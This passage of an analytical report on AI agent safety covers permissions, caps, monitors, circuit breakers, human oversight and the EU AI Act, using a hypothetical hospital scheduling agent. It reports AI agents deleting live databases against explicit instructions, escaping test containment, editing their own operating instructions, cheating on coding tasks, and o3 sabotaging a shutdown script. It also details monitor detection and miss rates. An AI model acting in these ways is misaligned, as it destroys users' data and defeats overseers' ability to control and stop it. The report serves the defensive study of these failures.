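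The rule that an insurer pays the victim first is harder to apply to other AI systems. A car crash is usually easy to see and happens at a known place and time, so an insurer can quickly establish that its customer's car was involved. The heart patient's family, by contrast, may not even know that software changed the list. Like a compensation fund, the rule would work better for unauthorised payments than for cases like this.

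California could ban Waymo from freeways without stopping its taxis in the city because the permit specified where they could drive. A hospital could similarly approve an agent for routine operations but not emergencies. Nobody has defined comparable areas of operation for a general-purpose agent that can use any website or write its own programs, so a regulator who discovered a danger might have to choose between banning the whole agent and leaving it alone.

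Regulators who want accident statistics for AI agents should also collect a measure of use equivalent to miles driven, such as the number of surgery lists an agent produces. Without it, they can count patient deaths but can't tell whether the agent is more dangerous than the clerks it replaced. They would also need to know how often the clerks made mistakes, and hospitals rarely keep records comparable to police crash reports.

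Fallback states need the most adaptation. A stationary car is often safe, but an agent that stops halfway through rearranging a surgery list may leave a patient without a slot. Restoring the previous list could cancel an emergency operation that staff have added since. An agent that tries to correct an error without checking what has changed would repeat the Cruise taxi's mistake.

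## Limits set before the system runs

A parent who gives a child a prepaid card with $20 on it can't predict what the child will buy, but knows the child can't spend more than $20. Engineers can limit an AI agent in the same way. They usually can't estimate how much harm to expect from an agent, because it is too complex and opaque for them to know how likely it is to take each possible act. But they can find the worst it could do in one step by working out which acts its permissions allow and which of those would do the most damage.

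IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's "action-space" (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) from its autonomy (its freedom to decide how to pursue a goal). A hospital can therefore let an agent plan freely while giving it few ways to act on its plans. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director could not deploy an agent without measures that limit its authority.

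Limits on single acts are not always enough. Mitchell and colleagues warn that steps which look safe separately can combine to cause harm.

### The deleted database

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software start-up. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test changes before release. It tried to fix a problem with its login details by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its backups. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

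Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token, or digital key, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent sent its command directly to Railway's servers, which carried it out at once. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS's chief executive, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, complaining that one command could erase the data and the backups without confirmation.

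A token with narrower permissions, a request for confirmation or a delay could each have prevented the loss. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by software. Its account is partly advertising for its safeguards, but the company has no obvious reason to claim falsely that the delay was missing.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database after he told it to make no more changes. Replit responded by separating the databases its agent uses for development from live ones.

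In both cases, people relied on written instructions, which a model may fail to follow. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could edit the files containing their own operating instructions. IMDA recommends building limits into the software around the agent where possible. If an agent should not use a tool, the hospital should block the tool as well as tell the agent not to use it.

### Permissions, caps and isolation

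Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires, and software rejects every other request. Someone has to work out what each task requires, and the agent gets stuck when it needs access that person didn't expect. People may then grant broad access to save trouble. Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create a Railway token gave the token more access than the work required.

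IMDA suggests a rule of thumb that an agent should never have more access than the person who authorises it. This rule would not have protected PocketOS's database if the developer was entitled to delete it. Narrowing a permission is also useless if the agent has a broader way to do the same thing. The agent Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, but it could run any command, so it wiped its whole email set-up.

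Caps limit how much an agent can spend or how often it can act. If an agent can make at most five payments a day of at most $100 each, and its owner checks her account every three days, the most she can lose between checks is:

5 × $100 × 3 = $1,500

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose payroll agent IMDA describes, sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer before each monthly run. Secure hardware outside the agent's control blocks anything above it.

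A tight spending cap can block a sensible but unusual purchase, and it still allows small losses. A cap of 1,000 francs would have stopped Sebastian Heyneman's agent from buying a sponsorship in Davos, but not OpenAI's Operator from spending $31.43 on groceries. Caps also have to apply to agents as a group, since 700 agents that can each spend $100 can spend $70,000 between them. Limits on the number of actions can stop an agent that keeps repeating itself. Some of Shapira and colleagues' agents wasted computing resources this way.

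Isolation keeps an agent in a "sandbox", an environment from which it cannot reach other systems. It also protects the agent from outsiders. In a trial that Google ran with Singapore's government, a chatbot set up to attack an agent sometimes got it to open arbitrary web addresses.

A completely isolated agent can't look anything up or deliver its work, so people usually leave some connection open, and each connection is a possible way out. OpenAI's test agents escaped through the internal store that supplied their software.

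### Approval, delay and reversal

Requiring a person to approve every action defeats much of the purpose of using an agent. Suppose the scheduling agent proposes 40 changes a night and a doctor needs four minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 2 hours and 40 minutes. If three of the changes affect urgent patients, checking only those would take 12 minutes.

IMDA recommends requiring human approval only for acts that are high-stakes, irreversible or out of character for the agent. Dayos, a software company, followed this approach when it gave its internal IT requests to an agent. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check it. The agent handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve.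 It may not handle the riskiest 10%, which include security changes.

People may still approve requests without reading them. IMDA suggests tracking how quickly reviewers respond and how often they reject requests. A low rejection rate could mean that reviewers are careless or that the agent makes few mistakes. A hospital could check which by inserting a few deliberately bad changes and counting how many the doctors catch. When nobody is available to approve an action, IMDA would have the system refuse it by default, but refusing can also cause harm, for example if an urgent patient needs a new slot overnight.

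Delays let people reverse a mistake only if they notice it in time. PocketOS noticed quickly that its database was gone. But if an agent quietly deletes an old file and the owner checks her files once a week, a 48-hour delay gives her only a 2 in 7 chance of noticing the loss before it becomes permanent.

It can also be hard to tell which acts are irreversible. IMDA gives scheduling meetings as an example of an act that is easy to reverse. Moving a patient down a surgery list is just as easy to reverse in the software, but the patient can't get back the hours he has lost. A hospital therefore has to classify acts by what they do to patients, which requires knowledge the agent's developer may not have.

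### Conditions of use and staged release

A firm can also limit the situations in which it uses an agent, just as California specifies where Waymo may drive. OCBC, a Singapore bank, uses agents to draft reports on where customers' wealth came from. The agents run only when a set procedure starts them, and people make the decisions.

Such a limit works only if something detects when the agent has reached it. Shapira and colleagues judged that their agents could carry out tasks but could not reliably identify tasks that were beyond them. Separate software or a person therefore has to check whether each case falls within the approved conditions. The narrower those conditions are, the more cases people have to handle.

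Staged release limits how many people an undiscovered fault can harm. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced two coding agents in October 2025, at first only for its own staff to use on low-risk systems. The agents could not connect to outside tools. GovTech is now extending them to other agencies while it adds controls.

A small first stage is unlikely to reveal a rare fault. If the scheduling agent endangers a patient on 1 list in 1,000, a trial at five hospitals for 30 nights produces 150 lists and has a 14% chance of including such a mistake. A trial of 3,000 lists has a 95% chance, though staff would still have to spot it. If the hospitals keep using their old lists during the trial and only compare the agent's lists with them, the agent's mistakes won't harm anyone.

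### The heart patient's night under each limit

Most of these limits would have saved the heart patient in one form but not in another:

| Limit | A version that would not have prevented the death | A version that probably would have |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent can edit only the surgery list | The agent cannot delay an urgent patient's operation |
| Caps | At most 20 changes a night | No urgent patient waits more than an hour longer |
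| Isolation | The agent cannot reach the internet | The agent edits a copy of the list, which staff check before using it |
| Approval | A person approves the deletion of records | A doctor approves any delay to an urgent patient |
| Delay | Staff can undo a change for 48 hours, but nobody looks | Changes to the list, beds and staff wait until someone reads them |
| Conditions of use | Surgery only | Routine operations only |
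| Staged release | A month at five hospitals | 3,000 lists that staff check but do not use, if they find and fix the fault |

Most of the limits that fail are sensible precautions against other accidents, such as deleted records or stolen data. They did not prevent the patient's death because the agent caused it with a single change of a kind it was supposed to make.

The wording of a limit also matters. If a rule stops the agent from moving the heart patient but lets it put four short operations ahead of him, his operation is still delayed. Most of the better versions depend on the hospital knowing that his case is urgent. If other software labels him routine by mistake, the permission, the cap, the doctor's approval and the restriction to routine operations all fail.

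Limits also can't make an agent act. If the patient gets worse overnight and the agent fails to move him up the list, he may die even though the agent stayed within every limit.

### Hazard analysis and safety cases

Engineers use hazard analysis to decide which limits a system needs. In one traditional method, they list each component and work out how it could break. This works poorly for an agent, which can cause harm when nothing has broken. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method called STPA, in which engineers start from the harm and work back to the commands that could lead to it. They then identify when it would be dangerous to give a command, to fail to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

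For the scheduling agent, the answers might include delaying an urgent patient, leaving a deteriorating patient in the same place on the list, moving someone up after the surgeon has gone home, and stopping halfway through rearranging the list. An analyst can find all of these without looking inside the model, but she has to know what commands the agent can give, so the method becomes harder to use as the agent's permissions grow.

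A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people. The operator has to explain why the platform is safe, and an inspector can challenge each step.

The hospital might claim that its agent will not dangerously delay an urgent patient when it runs overnight. It could support this in two ways:

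- It could argue that the agent ranks patients correctly. Opacity makes this hard to prove, because the evidence has to come mostly from tests, and a new version of the model may make the results out of date.
- It could argue that the agent is unable to delay urgent patients. An engineer can read the code that blocks such changes and try to get past it. This evidence survives a change of model, unless the new model is better at finding a way around the block.

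In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and three co-authors draw a similar distinction for advanced AI. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a disaster, that controls would prevent it, or that the model can be trusted. They expect developers to need the later arguments as models become more powerful. Opacity weakens the arguments that rely on trust more than it weakens the others.

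A safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger. A hospital could make the same mistake by assuming an AI agent is safe because it has a clean record.

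In court, a safety case may help either side. If it lists delayed surgery as a hazard, the developer can hardly deny that it foresaw the danger. But a developer that identified the hazard and blocked it has good evidence of reasonable care.

### Singapore's framework and American standards

IMDA's framework guides organisations that use agents. The May 2026 version draws on comments from more than 60 companies. It recommends limiting the risks before an agent starts work, making particular people accountable, adding technical controls, and telling users what the agent can do and what the users themselves are responsible for. IMDA wants each agent to have its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent, so that investigators can trace what it did. Changes such as a new model may require a full review. IMDA accepts that some risk will always remain and leaves each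 organisation to decide how much it can tolerate.

The framework's case studies come from the companies involved and contain almost no data on accidents, so they show that firms can apply these limits but not how much harm the limits prevent. IMDA is also cautious about the most autonomous products, and advises against running agents unsupervised for long periods if they are built with OpenClaw, the software Shapira and colleagues used.

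American work on standards is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative covering industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how to identify agents and control what they may do.

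In October, NIST and two security agencies issued more specific advice for organisations that train or test powerful agents with little supervision. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes this voluntary guidance as the federal government's most detailed on securing test environments. One of the ten practices in the guidance is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped containment again a day after the company restarted its tests.

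NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the policies or controls imposed on them. The deletion at PocketOS seems to fit, because the agent broke an explicit rule. The heart patient's death might not, since no explicit rule prevented the agent from moving him, although the definition includes implicit policies and a hospital plainly has one of protecting urgent patients. An organisation that sets few explicit limits will still find it easier to claim that its agents stayed within them.

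### How much freedom an agent needs

Every limit prevents some useful acts along with harmful ones. It blocks little useful work when the dangerous tasks are few and easy to recognise, as with Dayos's security changes, but more when dangerous and routine tasks look alike. Firms can sometimes tighten one limit and relax another. GovTech's developers were tired of approving commands, so GovTech let them run agents in sandboxes, where the agents can carry out some commands without approval.

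Mitchell and colleagues would rule out fully autonomous agents, which write and run their own code without fixed constraints. When developers control the code an agent can use, they can block dangerous functions, such as sending data to outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create functions nobody anticipated, including ways around its safeguards. Nobody can then list what the agent can do or know the worst case.

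Mitchell and colleagues found many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control. As a warning, they describe a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews prepared for war before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error.

Some people reply that advanced AI could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even a system as capable as a human should remain under some human control. A stronger reply is that people also make fatal mistakes, and human control does not always make a system safer. Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, although nobody can intervene in time to prevent most crashes. But the cars operate within fixed limits, so their record is better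 evidence for removing the operator than for removing the limits.

The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit has also become harder to defend. Claude's 11-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much an agent can achieve by writing code with little supervision. However, a proof checker rejected its mistakes, and a failed proof injures nobody. Developers might also object that if careful companies refuse to build such agents, less careful ones will. That objection supports a rule that binds every developer, though such a rule would be hard to enforce across borders.

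Such a rule would also have to specify what counts as a constraint. On paper, OpenAI's test agents were not fully autonomous, because they were supposed to stay inside their environment, but they got out. A regulator would have to test whether an agent can get past its limits, and could not rely on the developer's description of them.

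## Detecting and stopping harm while the system runs

Limits set in advance let some harmful acts through, because those acts look like ordinary work. The damage then depends largely on how long the system keeps going. As a rough rule:

loss ≈ harm per minute × minutes until the system stops

A faulty system can keep doing harm until someone, or other software, notices the problem, decides what to do and stops it. Suppose a faulty agent sends $2,000 of wrong payments a minute. If its owner needs 30 minutes to notice, 10 to decide and 5 to cut off its access, she loses $90,000. Software that did all three in one minute would limit the loss to $2,000.

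The rule assumes that harm builds up steadily. If an error spreads from one agent to others, each minute adds more harm than the last. An irreversible act such as wiping a database does its harm at once, so only a check before the act can help.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost control of its order-sending software for 45 minutes, which eventually cost it more than $460 million. The SEC (2013), the market regulator, found that Knight had left a defective, unused function in the software since 2005. A botched update in late July 2012 allowed new orders to trigger it. The function could not detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, it sent over 4 million orders and traded 397 million shares.

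The loss averages about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes of trading, but Knight did not lose all of it in that time. According to the SEC's order, quoted by Courthouse News, Knight held an unwanted $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies when the trading stopped, and had a $3.15 billion bet against the shares of 74 others. The loss came from these positions, so stopping the software kept them from growing but did not remove them.

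Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails that identified an error, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the software kept sending orders while staff looked for the fault. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight's risk-monitoring tool had no link to the order system, so it could not stop orders automatically when the firm exceeded its financial limits. Staff attempted a repair by removing the new code from the servers where it was working, but this made things worse because the old function started running there too.

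The SEC penalised Knight under the Market Access Rule, which took effect in 2011. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the rule requires brokers with direct access to a market to maintain controls reasonably designed to manage the risks. Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC criticised Knight for lacking a simple check that compared the orders leaving its software with those that had entered it. Such a check would also work on an opaque AI agent, because it can detect an error without identifying its cause.

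The SEC also found that Knight had mostly checked whether its existing controls worked as intended, when it should have asked what would happen if the software malfunctioned. A hospital could make the same mistake by confirming that its agent's spending cap works without asking what would happen if the surgery list were wrong.

### Monitors that check an agent's acts

Knight needed a monitor that could count orders. An AI agent's acts are usually too varied for counting, so developers now use a second AI model to check them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent. The agent can read files and edit the user's project without a check. For riskier acts, the monitor first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans towards blocking, then takes longer to review any it flagged. If it still blocks the act, the agent receives the reason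 and usually finds a safer way to continue.

This monitor receives the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might mislead it. However, OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) found that a monitor that read a coding model's written reasoning caught 95% of its cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only its actions. The two kinds of monitor can be used together, one to detect dangerous commands and the other to detect bad intentions.

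*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitor at OpenAI. It reviews only actions that would take the agent outside its sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside. The monitor reviewed the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

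Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds results from later tests of its monitor. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate test of the same product with deliberately ambiguous requests for tasks such as cancelling a job or restarting a service.

| Test | Harmful acts caught | Harmless acts wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real acts that went beyond what the user wanted, and 10,000 ordinary acts | 83% | 0.4% |
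| Anthropic: 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 94% | Not applicable |
| Anthropic: 1,053 showings of a dangerous command | 89% | Not reported |
| Trębacz and colleagues: invented cases of an agent overstepping | 90% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Trębacz and colleagues: invented cases of outsiders planting instructions | 99% | As above |
| BestHub: 253 acts that followed ambiguous requests | 19% | 20% |

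The 83% is the most relevant figure for everyday mistakes, but with only 52 cases the true rate could be between about 70% and 91%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but misclassified the act as one the user had agreed to. Ambiguous requests make it harder to tell whether the user agreed, which helps explain the very low score in the last row. In that test, more than a third of the acts also never reached the monitor, because they belonged to categories that Anthropic lets through unchecked.

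Detection rates depend heavily on the test. A monitor that catches 90% of dangerous computer commands may not catch 90% of dangerous changes to a hospital's surgery list. The hospital would have to test the monitor with deliberately bad changes, as it would test its doctors. Such tests can also improve a monitor. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's monitor and the monitor was strengthened, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

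### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms if harmful acts are rare. Suppose 1 act in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful acts but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million acts, the results would be:

| | Harmful acts | Harmless acts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

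The share of alarms that are real is:

90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is for a harmful act. If reviewing each alarm took five minutes, staff would work about 840 hours to find 90 harmful acts. With the rates Anthropic measured on real acts, where 83% of harmful acts were caught and 0.4% of harmless ones were flagged, about 1 alarm in 49 would be for a harmful act.

Adding a second stage to a monitor reduces false alarms but usually makes it miss more harm. The quick first stage of Anthropic's monitor wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. Adding a slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

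Another remedy is to check only the acts most likely to do harm. Suppose a hospital uses the first monitor only on changes affecting urgent patients, and 1 in 100 of those changes is harmful. Nearly half of the monitor's alarms would then flag harmful changes, although the monitor is no more accurate than before.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. An alarm that only makes the agent try another way delays it by a few seconds, but a doctor woken by false alarms may stop answering any alarms after the first fifty.

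### Circuit breakers and shutdown

A circuit breaker stops a whole system once some measure crosses a threshold. For most of the trading day, American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7%. Anthropic's coding agent stops and asks the user for input after the monitor blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the session ends if no user is available. OpenAI's monitor also stops an agent after repeatedly refusing its actions.

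A single block may well be a false alarm, but several in a row are stronger evidence of a real problem. If each harmless act had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, three blocks in a row would happen by chance about once in 16 million tries. Blocks are not independent in practice, because an agent may keep attempting the same harmless act, but a run of them still justifies a closer look.

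A circuit breaker could stop the scheduling agent after it delayed five urgent patients in one night. This would limit the damage from a bad update that misranked everyone, but it would not have saved the heart patient, because the agent delayed only him.

Shutting an agent down requires closing its program, cutting off its access to other systems, stopping any agents it has created and withdrawing commands that are waiting to run. None of these steps should depend on the agent's cooperation. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 test runs, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Engineers should therefore put the off switch in separate software that the agent cannot change.

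The hospital also needs a fallback state, because patients still need surgery when the agent is off. It could return to the last list a doctor approved, after checking what has changed since, or use its old rule-based program. It could also let the agent keep suggesting changes but not make them.

### When stopping midway is dangerous

If a circuit breaker stops the agent halfway through swapping two patients' slots, the heart patient may have lost his 9 a.m. slot without getting another.

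Database engineers use transactions to group several changes so that either all take effect or none do. If the agent stops partway through swapping two patients' surgery slots, the database restores both patients to their original slots. But a transaction covers only the records inside it. If the agent has already told the second patient to stop eating before surgery, the database can't undo the message. For each step outside the database, engineers need to plan a second step that makes up for the first, such as a phone call to the patient. Some steps have no remedy, so the agent should take them last.

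Some tasks cannot be paused safely. If an agent controls the dose of a drug that keeps a patient's blood pressure up, stopping the drug could kill the patient, and continuing the last dose could also be dangerous. The hospital needs a simple backup controller that takes over immediately and a nurse close enough to act.

The cost of stopping also affects how a monitor should respond to an alarm. Suppose an alarm has a 2% chance of being real, and a real one would mean $100,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $2,000. Suppose also that blocking the single act costs $10 in delay, pausing the agent until morning costs $500, and shutting it down halfway through a list costs $20,000. The monitor should then block the act or pause the agent, but not shut it down. At a 30% chance, the expected harm would be $30,000, and a shutdown would be worth its cost if nothing milder could prevent the harm.

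### How well people supervise systems that rarely fail

Firms often respond to concerns about unattended agents by putting a person on call, but waiting for that person to respond delays stopping the system. If an agent makes four changes a minute and the person needs 15 minutes to wake up, log in and understand the alert, the agent makes 60 more changes unless it pauses in the meantime. The alert also has to reach someone with the authority to act on it. Knight's emails went to a group of staff who did nothing, and leaders at OpenAI missed the significance of warnings their own staff had seen.

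A person who watches for errors without any alert has a harder job, because people are bad at spotting rare events. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners look for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

People also watch a machine less closely when it seems dependable. In a 1993 experiment by the psychologists Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. They caught 82% of its failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges did much better, but few firms would pay someone just to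 watch one agent.

Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the supposed AI rating was right, but 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%.

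The most direct evidence about AI agents comes from the August 2026 study in which Anthropic compared its monitor with people. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent and approve or refuse the agent's commands. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while the monitor blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

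The testers refused only six commands that the monitor would have allowed. Adding the testers to the monitor would therefore have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, or 943 of the 1,053.

Anthropic sells the monitor, and real users might be more careful than the testers, who had less to lose from a mistake because they were not working on their own projects. But real users approve 97% of the agent's requests, and the monitor also did better in Anthropic's review of real sessions. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with human approval included serious harm that the user had not clearly asked for, versus 2.4% of those with the monitor. Users chose which mode to work in, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they did.

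People review an agent's work better when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but only 3% of its requests to run a single command. Users probably reject some plans because of taste rather than danger, but the higher rate suggests that they read the plans. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

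A remote supervisor who only watches an agent's actions is a weak safeguard against rare errors, and a hospital that relied on her would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen that she would miss one. She can be an effective safeguard if software picks out the few actions that need her judgment and the agent waits for her answer. For example, a doctor who gets a call about one delayed heart operation, with the patient's records in front of her, has the information and authority to intervene.

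### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act's rules on oversight, safe failure and incident reports apply mostly to systems it classifies as high-risk, which may not include the scheduling agent. In the table, "supplier" means the company that puts the system on the market.

| Duty | Who has it | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Supplier | People must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and halt it in a safe state | December 2027 or August 2028 |
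| Robustness (Article 15) | Supplier | The system must be resilient to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Oversight in use (Article 26) | The organisation using the system | Assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if it may be dangerous | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Supplier | Report serious incidents to national authorities | August 2026, though its effect before December 2027 is uncertain |
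| Incident reports for the most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55) | Developer of the model | Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay | August 2025 |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems that the Act lists by their use, such as emergency triage, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. A type of system already on the market by the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. Suppliers therefore have a reason to release systems before the deadline.

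Article 14 requires a stop button or a similar procedure, and overseers who know that people tend to trust machines too much. Knowing about this tendency does not remove it, and a stop button is useless until somebody notices a problem. Article 15 mentions fail-safe plans only as one way to make a system robust. A supplier could probably meet both Articles most convincingly with a system that pauses automatically and lets a person decide what happens next.

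According to Reed and colleagues, a user has an absolute duty to suspend a system once they have reason to think it may be dangerous. They warn that thorough monitoring, like thorough testing, produces evidence against the firm that does it, so firms may prefer to monitor as little as possible.

It is less clear when suppliers must start reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start date, and the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not postpone it. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A supplier could argue that it has no duty to report incidents until then.

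Once the duty applies in full, the supplier must report as soon as it establishes a likely link between its system and the incident. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets the maximum delay at 15 days after the supplier learns of most serious incidents, 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread breach of the law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For medical devices, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because EU law on those devices has its own reporting rules.

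The supplier must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This protects evidence an injured person may need, but the supplier should not leave the agent running while it waits. 500 hospitals using the scheduling agent once a night would produce another 5,000 lists during the ten days allowed for reporting a death. If 1 list in 1,000 contained a dangerous ranking, about five more patients would be at risk.
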